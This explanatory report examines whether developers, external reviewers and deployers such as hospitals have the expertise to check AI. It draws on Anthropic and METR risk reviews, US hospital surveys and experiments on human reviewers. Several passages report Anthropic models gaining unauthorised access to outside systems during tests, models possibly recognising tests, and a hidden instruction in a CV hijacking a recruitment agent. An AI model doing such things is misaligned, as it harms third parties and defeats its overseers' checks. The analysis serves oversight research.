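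*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent's search to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

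No human staff could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the check was possible only with automation. But the first search failed because it looked in too few places, and the company learned this only because people were preparing the records for an outside evaluator.

### Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers split the main conclusion into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. Specialists then look for weak evidence, gaps between claims and dangers it leaves out. Companies in aviation and nuclear power have used this process for decades.

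*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, had four authors, two internal reviewers and an outside review by METR. Its successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is 186 pages long. The part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals, rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, deliberately engineered misalignment, the safeguards that would limit the damage, and whether the company has thought of all the important dangers.

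A reviewer needs to know what harm a known flaw could cause to challenge the second claim, and how training creates goals and how auditors miss them to challenge the third. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which weakens several of the claims.

In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods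 would detect a higher risk if one arose.

So the outside experts could support the conclusion, but not most of the reasons that would keep it true as models improve. Limited capability is reassuring only until the next large improvement in capability. If safeguards or good training had kept the risk low, that protection might carry over to a stronger model.

The reviewers' access was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader of the published report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

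In May, METR had reached a similar split verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous report, on the risk that AI might automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer with access only to the report could have spotted the weak survey but would have lacked the evidence to make up for it.

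That October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, including company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

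Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. On this view, hiring more auditors would not be enough, because auditors need a standard to audit against. METR's record largely supports this view. Its reviewers found errors, but their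 conclusions depended on their own judgement of incomplete evidence.

Well-staffed developers also miss ordinary mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Expertise that a developer spends once

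Developers have a good reply to the worry about missing experts, which is that most of these proposals were meant for developers rather than for hospitals or recruitment firms. The developer does the difficult work once, and every customer benefits. Suppose a developer spends 2,000 expert hours auditing a model that 10,000 organisations use. That is 12 minutes per organisation. If each organisation needed its own expert for two hours a week, together they would need about a million hours a year. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio could easily be as large.

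The reply holds for risks that come with the model itself, which the developer can settle before release. A model's hidden objective is present in every deployment. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it can do so for any customer, and a filter that blocks the explanation protects all of them. Most deployers could not check for these risks, as the fourth team's failure suggests, and spreading the experts across thousands of small firms would make their work worse.

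But deployers get this benefit only if the developer's experts find the problem, and METR's reviews give only moderate confidence that they would. Those experts also focus mostly on catastrophes. In its August report, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm through customers' use of its models as less likely than through its own internal use, and most of its detailed argument about safeguards concerns internal use. That priority is sensible in a document about catastrophic risk, but a hospital would not learn from it whether a tool built on the model misses small bleeds in older patients.

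### Risks that arise at the deployer

Other risks arise only when an organisation connects the system to its own data, gives it permissions and decides what to use it for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, sorts uses into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. Healthcare and legal systems are in the critical tier, where harm may be irreversible. Managing financial accounts is in the high tier, scheduling in the moderate tier, and drafting text that a person will check in the low tier. One model could serve customers in all four tiers, and its developer may not know which tier a customer's use belongs to, so somebody at the deployer has to work it out. The review warns of organisations that use safeguards suited to the low tier for high-tier and critical uses, often because they deploy faster than they assess the risks.

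Suppose the recruitment firm with 12 employees gives an AI agent access to its mailbox and applicant database, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to rank that CV first. The agent may follow it, because language models do not reliably separate their instructions from the material they read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 such test cases, in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

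The developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, which helps all its customers, but the firm controls how much damage a successful attack can do because it sets the agent's permissions. If the agent can only read CVs and suggest a ranking, the damage is limited to a candidate getting an interview they don't deserve. If it can also send emails and export the database, an attacker might obtain every applicant's personal details. Restricting those permissions may take only a few minutes, but someone at the firm has to know that they matter. The developer could help by making narrow permissions the default, although a firm that wants the agent to send emails will switch that permission on.

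Specialists get such settings wrong too. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its records happened in test environments built by the same outside evaluation partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Both the models' behaviour and the misconfiguration contributed to the harm. Better training might have made the models stop when they reached a real system, and a correct configuration would have kept them from reaching one. A recruitment firm that connects an agent to its mailbox is less likely to get the configuration right than a company whose business is building security tests.

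Local data creates a different problem, which can occur even when the tool is configured correctly. The head-scan tool may pass every test the provider runs and still lose accuracy on a hospital's new scanner. To detect this, the hospital needs local evaluation, which means testing the tool on its own data and cases. A radiologist would have to establish the correct readings for a sample of scans, and someone with statistical training would have to decide whether the sample was large enough to show a drop in accuracy. The provider could do the calculations for all its customers, but the hospital has the scans and the later diagnoses.

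An agent's memory can also change after the sale. Syed and colleagues describe agents that store information from one session and reuse it in another, so one person's health data might appear in someone else's conversation. A provider can test the memory system before release, but the records it later accumulates belong to the deployer.

Syed and colleagues want safety work to continue throughout an agent's life. Their framework has six phases, from specification and design through training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring, and each phase requires collecting evidence and making a decision. Nobody has yet tested whether following the framework reduces harm. A firm that buys its agent can leave training to the provider but must handle deployment and monitoring itself, and the framework's escalation procedures depend on the firm having someone to escalate problems to.

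## Surveys of who has staff to check AI

Local evaluation is better documented at American hospitals than at any other group of deployers. Hospitals also employ many people with domain expertise, so they should find it easier than most deployers do. Even so, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that about a third of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 did not report any of three basic checks (testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after installation) for most of those models.

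### How the hospital survey works

Each year the American Hospital Association sends a survey on information technology to the chief executives of US hospitals. It asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's systems, typically the chief information officer, fill it in. A federal health agency funds the survey, and its staff analysed the 2023 and 2024 rounds in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Of non-federal acute care hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024, more than 2,200 each time.

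These surveys count as predictive AI any model that shows a risk score or recommendation in a patient's electronic health record, such as the chance of sepsis or a missed appointment. This includes long-established statistical formulas as well as machine learning, so some of the "AI" in these figures is fairly simple. By this definition, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier.

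*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and outside any hospital group than those that did. Both research teams gave extra weight to respondents of the under-represented types. That corrects for having too few rural hospitals in the sample, but not for differences between the rural hospitals that answered and those that did not. A hospital with nobody to check its AI may also have nobody with time to fill in a survey about it, so the real figures are probably somewhat worse than the published ones.

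### Why one survey produced both 61% and 80%

Two analyses of the 2023 survey seem to contradict each other. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 73% for bias. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues report 61% and 44% in *Health Affairs*, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). Both teams started with the same 2,425 hospitals, and Jordan Everson worked on both analyses.

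Most of the difference comes from hospitals that test only some of their models. The Association asked hospitals what share of their models had been evaluated using data from the hospital or its health system. Respondents could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". The 80% and 73% include every hospital that had evaluated at least a few models. Counting only those that answered "all" or "most" lowers the figures to 63% and 44%, almost exactly what Nong and colleagues found. They also wrote that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated" models for bias, which fits the stricter count.

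Blank answers could explain the remaining two-point difference on accuracy. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that skipped the question. If Nong and colleagues counted those hospitals as not testing, a blank rate of 2% or 3% would be enough to produce it.

| Analysis | What counts as testing | Accuracy, 2023 | Bias, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | At least a few models | 80% | 73% | 82% | 74% |
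| Chang and colleagues | All or most models | 63% | 44% | 71% | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues | All or most models | 62.6% | 45% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| Nong and colleagues | Probably all or most models | 61% | 44% | – | – |
| Everson and colleagues | All or most models | – | – | 65.6% | 52.9% |

The last row is lower partly because Everson and colleagues included hospitals whose models run outside the health record, and these hospitals probably test less. All five rows come from the same survey, so their agreement shows that the researchers calculated correctly but not that the hospitals answered accurately.

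The stricter count is the better guide to whether a hospital can check its AI. The looser count includes a hospital that has tested only one of its ten models, even though its patients are still exposed to the nine untested ones. The stricter count also has a flaw, because it would exclude a hospital that carefully tests its sepsis model but ignores four scheduling tools.

The trend also differs between the two counts. On the looser count, testing for bias barely changed between 2023 and 2024. On the stricter count, it rose by 13 percentage points, while the share of hospitals testing only some or a few models fell from 29% to 17%. So the improvement seems to have come mainly from hospitals that already tested some models and extended testing to more, and few hospitals that did no testing appear to have started.

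In 2024, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring after installation. Subtracting these from the hospitals outside the looser count leaves only about 3% that said they had tested no models for accuracy, and about 5% for bias. The Association had asked for the best-informed person at each hospital to respond. At some hospitals that answered "don't know", a clinical department may have tested the models without telling the IT office, but even then the person running the hospital's systems could not have said which models were safe to rely on.

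### Which hospitals test their models

The table shows the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues by hospital type. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. Chang and colleagues do not say which count they used for this breakdown, but the figures average out to the stricter count.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests for accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after installation |
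|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

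Hospitals that belong to a system, meaning a group under common ownership or management, are 35 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to test AI for accuracy. Large hospitals are only nine points more likely to do so than small ones. A 60-bed hospital in a large group can rely on the group's data scientists, whereas an independent hospital of the same size has to find its own. This is some evidence that a deployer does not need experts on site if it belongs to an organisation that employs them.

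The gap between system members and independent hospitals is also growing. In 2023 it was 22 points for accuracy, with system members at 66% and independents at 44%. In 2024 system members were ten points higher, while independents were at 41%. The independents' three-point drop is small enough to be chance, because the 2024 figure comes from only about 170 independent hospitals that use AI.

About two-thirds of the hospitals that use predictive AI without reporting that they tested most of it for accuracy belong to hospital systems, which own more than two-thirds of all hospitals. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 use predictive AI and about 22 use it without reporting such testing. Of every 100 system members, 86 use it and about 21 do so without reporting such testing. Independent hospitals that use predictive AI are much less likely to report testing most of it, but the two groups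 have similar overall rates because most independent hospitals do not use predictive AI.

The figures for system members may overstate how many hospitals have had a model tested on their own patients. The survey question allows testing on data from "your hospital or health system", so a system that tests a model once on pooled records can report the test for all its hospitals. That test could miss a problem at a hospital with an unusual scanner or an older population. Some systems may also have given the same answers for many hospitals. In 2024, 83% of for-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy and 83% for bias, and in 2023 both figures were 85%. Every other type of hospital tested for accuracy noticeably more often than for bias. A few large chains giving identical answers for all their hospitals would produce that pattern. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample provide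 far fewer than 222 independent responses.

### Building models and buying them

Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them. Nong and colleagues say this is because building and evaluating a model take similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 55% of those in health systems had built at least some of it, compared with 23% of independent hospitals.

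In 2024, 80% of AI-using hospitals, and 82% of independent ones, also had models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. About a quarter of AI-using hospitals had no other source in 2023. Their models come already connected to their records, and they may never need to hire anyone who understands how the models work. That would leave them the least able to notice when a model suits other hospitals' patients better than their own.

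Testing also varied by records supplier. Among hospitals that used the market-leading company, 80% tested most of their predictive AI for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other suppliers. Chang and colleagues do not establish why. The leading company may provide better testing tools, or richer hospitals with more staff may be more likely to choose it. If the tools are the reason, a supplier could increase testing at thousands of hospitals without any of them hiring an expert.

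Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. An increase that large in one year may partly reflect a change in how people filled in the survey. But a hospital that does not know who developed its model would struggle to report a fault to the developer.

Nong and colleagues suggest five possible reasons that hospitals skip evaluation, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*: cost, lack of technical capacity, underestimating the harm, having no financial incentive to test, and believing that nobody requires it. The survey did not ask hospitals for their reasons. Those reasons matter for policy, because training more experts would not help a hospital that could test its models but sees no reason to.

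Hospitals are less likely to test models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk. Two administrative uses, billing and scheduling, grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, rising by 25 and 16 percentage points among hospitals with predictive AI.

### A committee in charge

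In 2024 the Association asked for the first time who was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Two-thirds of hospitals using AI named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 56% a broader committee such as one for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one of these, and 3% named nobody.

Having someone in charge of evaluation evidently does not ensure that evaluation takes place. While 97% of hospitals say they have somebody accountable, 71% report testing most of their models for accuracy, so at least 26% have somebody accountable and do not report such testing. For bias, the figure is at least 40%.

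Chang and colleagues compare having several accountable bodies to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. The comparison works only if the bodies do different jobs and none leaves the work to another, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified in hiring. The survey did not cover how many people do the evaluation, their qualifications, the hours they spend on it, or whether they have ever stopped the hospital from using a model.

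A case at the University of California, San Francisco, shows what a competent check can involve. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a scheduling tool, included with the health records software, that predicted which patients would miss their appointments so that the clinic could double-book those slots. Clinicians worked out that the tool used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If both patients turned up, each would get less time with the doctor, and the patients double-booked most often would tend to come from the same groups. Instead of double-booking, the health system decided to offer likely absentees flexible times, video appointments or help with transport and childcare.

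An accuracy test alone would not have revealed this problem, because the tool could have predicted absences perfectly and still harmed those patients. Somebody had to examine the tool's inputs, know how a crowded clinic works, and have enough influence to change the policy. A smaller hospital with the same tool could truthfully report that a committee was accountable for it, even if nobody there had asked what happens when two double-booked patients both arrive.

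### Generative AI and the limits of the testing figures

These testing figures all concern predictive models. The 2024 survey did not ask whether hospitals had evaluated generative AI, which produces new text such as a draft message to a patient. Hospitals have since adopted it quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 survey, which 55% of hospitals answered, and found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

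Richwine and colleagues compare the 77% with 32% in 2024, but the 2024 figure covered only generative AI built into the health record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so hospitals' use of this built-in AI roughly doubled in a year. That is still remarkable growth for a hospital technology, though 61% is only slightly above the 56% of hospitals that, in 2024, either had it or planned to adopt it within a year.

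The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. About a third of hospitals use AI to write discharge summaries, and about a third have a chatbot for patients. Hospitals can check a risk score against what later happened to the patient, but there is usually no such outcome for a clinical note, so someone who was in the room or who listens to a recording has to judge whether the note is right. The doctor who signs the note is usually the only reviewer, and none of the survey figures show how carefully doctors review the notes.

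Richwine and colleagues report which tools hospitals use and who developed them, but give no figures on testing. The best available indication of whether hospitals using generative AI can check it is therefore how they checked predictive models earlier. In 2024, Everson and colleagues grouped hospitals by how many of the three checks they applied to most of their predictive models. Their figures imply that, among hospitals using both generative and predictive AI, about 23% did none of the three checks and 47% did all three.

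After allowing for other differences, hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those that did one to be using generative AI already, rather than planning to use it the following year. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals wanted more evidence before adopting it. Hospitals that used predictive models from their records company were much more likely to be early adopters. The company's product range therefore seems to have influenced adoption more than the hospital's ability to check what it was buying.

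The 2025 survey also asked about tools that help read medical images, like the one in the head-scan example, which earlier surveys had not listed separately. That year, 55% of hospitals had such a tool, and 73% of those got it entirely from somewhere other than their records company. A hospital may therefore depend on several providers, each with its own instructions and procedure for reporting faults, and the same few people have to keep up with all of them.

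### Rural hospitals

Rural hospitals are less likely than urban ones to use predictive AI and less likely to test it when they do. Testing is slightly less common at critical access hospitals, a federal category of small, remote hospitals with at most about 25 beds, than at rural hospitals overall. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals used predictive AI. Of the hospitals that used it, 59% tested most of it for accuracy and 47% monitored most of it after installation.

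Being rural does not seem to be the main obstacle to hospitals adopting AI. When Huang and colleagues compared otherwise similar hospitals, those in metropolitan areas were only about four percentage points more likely to use machine learning. Hospitals that belonged to a system were 27 points more likely to use it, and those with a leading records supplier were 21 points more likely. Richwine and colleagues found no significant effect of location in the 2025 data after adjusting for such differences. Rural hospitals lag mostly because more of them are small and independent. These comparisons cover adoption, and the same may or may not be true of testing.

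Distance from a city may still matter for the most isolated hospitals. A study by Nicole Summers-Gabr of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that hospitals in areas not next to a metropolitan area were less likely to adopt AI. Summers-Gabr told Arkansas Business that a small community beside a city can probably use the city's resources, while a more distant one cannot. That should be as true of specialists as of software, since a hospital 20 miles from a university can borrow a statistician more easily than one 200 miles away.

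Evidence from elsewhere is a poor substitute for local testing at rural hospitals. KFF Health News cites a paper that found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare from 2010 to April 2025, few of which looked at implementation or outcomes. Developers usually test their tools at large academic hospitals and train them on data from urban patients. The hospitals that most need local tests therefore often have the fewest staff to run them.

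Public money is speeding up AI adoption in rural health care. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that many states are spending part of their share of the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program on AI for rural health organisations. Utah officials expressed interest in using the programme for an experiment in which AI handles prescription refill requests. Zionts and Tahir found it unclear how well states will track the results of the technology they pay for.

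The money could also help with checking. Richwine and colleagues think the programme might help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI, and Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, argues for investing in hospitals that lack the funds to evaluate AI and introduce it safely, according to *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026). But if a state buys a sepsis model for 30 small hospitals, somebody has to check it at each one. The shortage of reviewers gets worse unless the grant also pays for staff or a shared testing service.

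### From hospitals to other deployers

Most organisations that use AI probably have less capacity to test it than hospitals do. A hospital has an IT department, or at least a contractor, and professional staff who can tell when an output is clinically wrong. Even a 25-bed hospital has to staff its wards day and night, so it will often have more employees than the typical American business that uses AI. If four in ten independent hospitals with predictive AI test most of it for accuracy, the share among 12-person recruitment firms is unlikely to be higher, though this is an inference and does not estimate that share.

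Data on government-owned hospitals are limited evidence about public bodies in general. These hospitals are less likely than non-profit hospitals to use predictive AI. Among hospitals that use it, 53% of government-owned ones test most of it for accuracy, compared with 72% of non-profits. Many government-owned hospitals are small and independent, which may explain the gap just as well as public ownership does. Hospital data are also weak evidence about the staffing of a welfare office, a police force or the regulator that is supposed to supervise them.

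Surveys in other sectors can easily overstate how many deployers have staff to check AI, because of who answers them. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 deployers employ a specialist in AI governance, and all 100 specialists belong to the same professional association. A survey of the association's members would find a specialist at every organisation, although the true share is 1%. Consultancies that survey large companies and security vendors that survey their own customers have a similar problem, and they also have a commercial interest in the answer. Their figures can describe how organisations with enough staff arrange the work, but not how many organisations have nobody to do it. The hospital survey is more useful because it goes to hospitals whether or not they employ anyone who works on AI.

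The hospital questions mostly measure systemic oversight. They do not cover the radiologist who checks each scan, or whether a hospital has a red team or an incident responder for AI. Counting cyber-security staff would be only a partial substitute. A security team knows how to isolate a hacked computer, and it could probably deal with a hidden instruction that made an AI agent leak applicants' details. But if the head-scan tool starts missing small bleeds, the security team receives no alert because there has been no intrusion and the software is running normally, so the hospital needs a clinician to recognise the failure.

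### How much there is to check

A deployer with few experts may also have little for them to check. An independent hospital that uses one risk score needs far less testing than a large hospital group that uses dozens of models. Percentages of organisations without testing staff don't reflect this difference.

Independent hospitals that adopt AI tend to have somewhat fewer kinds of tool to check than hospitals that belong to a system, but they are much less likely to have anyone to check them. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 applied it to an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes listed in the survey. After allowing for size, supplier and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that system members had only about 1.6 more uses than independent hospitals.

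The number of uses is still a crude measure, because a hospital can do more harm with one bad sepsis model than with five bad scheduling tools. To compare need with capacity, a survey would have to ask each deployer what its most consequential system does, who would notice if it started failing, and when the deployer last restricted or withdrew a system because of a test. The last question would be especially useful because a hospital that tests nothing can still set up a committee, but would find it harder to name a model that the committee switched off.

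## Experiments on reviewers working without help

A survey can establish that a hospital has a reviewer, but testing whether that person would notice a wrong output requires experiments in which researchers already know which outputs are wrong. Such experiments can show deployers how much expertise raises the catch rate and whether expertise alone is enough. In four experiments that compared levels of skill, the most expert participants caught about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many errors as the least expert. In three of the four, the experts still missed about half the errors.

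### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small coding tasks to do with an AI agent. Participants told the agent what to build, and it wrote the code straight into the file. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, though the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

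In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining third, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Each participant did one task of each kind, saw the results for those three solutions, and then did three more tasks.

One silent defect was in code that added up what each member owed. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

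Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but they resolved the silent defect in only 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Those percentages come from few people. Six beginners resolved two of 12 defects, and seven advanced programmers resolved eight of 14.

People who often handed long tasks to an AI agent were not measurably better or worse at finding its mistakes than people who rarely did. A deployer therefore cannot assume that its most frequent AI user will be a good reviewer.

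Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. About two-thirds of the failures came from people who never got beyond generic checking. They needed to think of the refund, which requires some understanding of both billing and code.

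Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their average confidence barely changed after they saw their first-round results. Time spent was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

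The order of tasks may matter too. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, reviewers of accurate systems may miss more silent defects because they see long runs of correct outputs.

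The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret. Participants' checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. They might have learned from practice, or their first-round results might have led them to expect traps, as one participant said in an interview. Reviewers at work seldom learn which of their judgments were right after only three outputs.

The 39% average depends heavily on which six tasks, and which defects, the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent had merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

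### Experts judging an AI judge

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so a catch rate alone can't show whether a reviewer has good judgment. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, also measured the false-alarm rate. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos for a particular kind of learner. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos on ten criteria. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

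The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with others at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it, but an expert who has already scored the video and thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to revise. Keeping their own scores mostly protected these experts, because few of their revisions moved towards a planted error. Failing to act would be more worrying in a hospital where the AI's finding stands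 unless somebody changes it, because private disagreement would not help the patient.

The experts were also experts in teaching, and some mistakes require knowledge of the subject being taught. In a video on cell division, the narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage, a mistake that took a biologist's knowledge to catch. The AI noticed it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required such outside knowledge, so 44% may be too high for mistakes of that kind.

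The right answers are open to dispute because one researcher settled them after reading the AI's comments, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. But a measure related to the catch rate, the experts' ability to separate good scores from bad ones, was almost the same under four alternative ways of setting the right answer.

### Good judgement and readiness to object

Signal detection theory explains why researchers need both rates. Suppose every output makes a reviewer somewhat suspicious. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

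The results then depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, called discrimination, and on how readily the reviewer objects, which is set by the reviewer's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong outputs but also rejects more correct ones, and it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgement.

The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

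d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who cannot tell wrong from right has equal rates and a d′ of 0. The EduPanel experts' rates of 44% and 10% give a d′ of about 1.1.

In the table, a reviewer with those rates takes one of two hypothetical training courses and then checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

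| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 10% | 22 | 95 | 1.1 |
| After a course that only makes people warier | 70% | 27% | 35 | 257 | 1.1 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 1.8 |

A trainer who tested people only on wrong outputs would see the same success in both cases. The warier reviewer catches 13 more errors but also rejects 162 more correct outputs. That could be worthwhile if the errors are missed haemorrhages and a colleague can take a second look, but it would not be for a doctor working alone on a night shift.

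In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions, slightly more than the 44% catch rate of the EduPanel experts. But they also had a false-alarm rate of 26% on the correct assertions, so their d′ was only about 0.6. They were as confident about the incorrect assertions as about the correct ones. The tasks are too different to rank programmers against teachers, but the catch rates alone are misleading because they put the programmers ahead even though their d′ was lower.

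### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have often tested whether experience protects people against automation bias. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy least among the most experienced radiologists. The table below shows the figures for that experiment, as given in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, along with two later experiments. It compares the corneal photograph results with those of the same doctors working alone on the same images, and the other results with cases where the AI's advice was correct.

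| Task | Reviewers | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Corneal photographs | 7 corneal specialists | 60.3% | 53.2% |
| Corneal photographs | 7 other board-certified ophthalmologists | 58.7% | 30.2% |
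| Corneal photographs | 9 residents (doctors in training) | 53.1% | 32.7% |
| Breast-imaging reports | 10 advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Breast-imaging reports | 10 early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |

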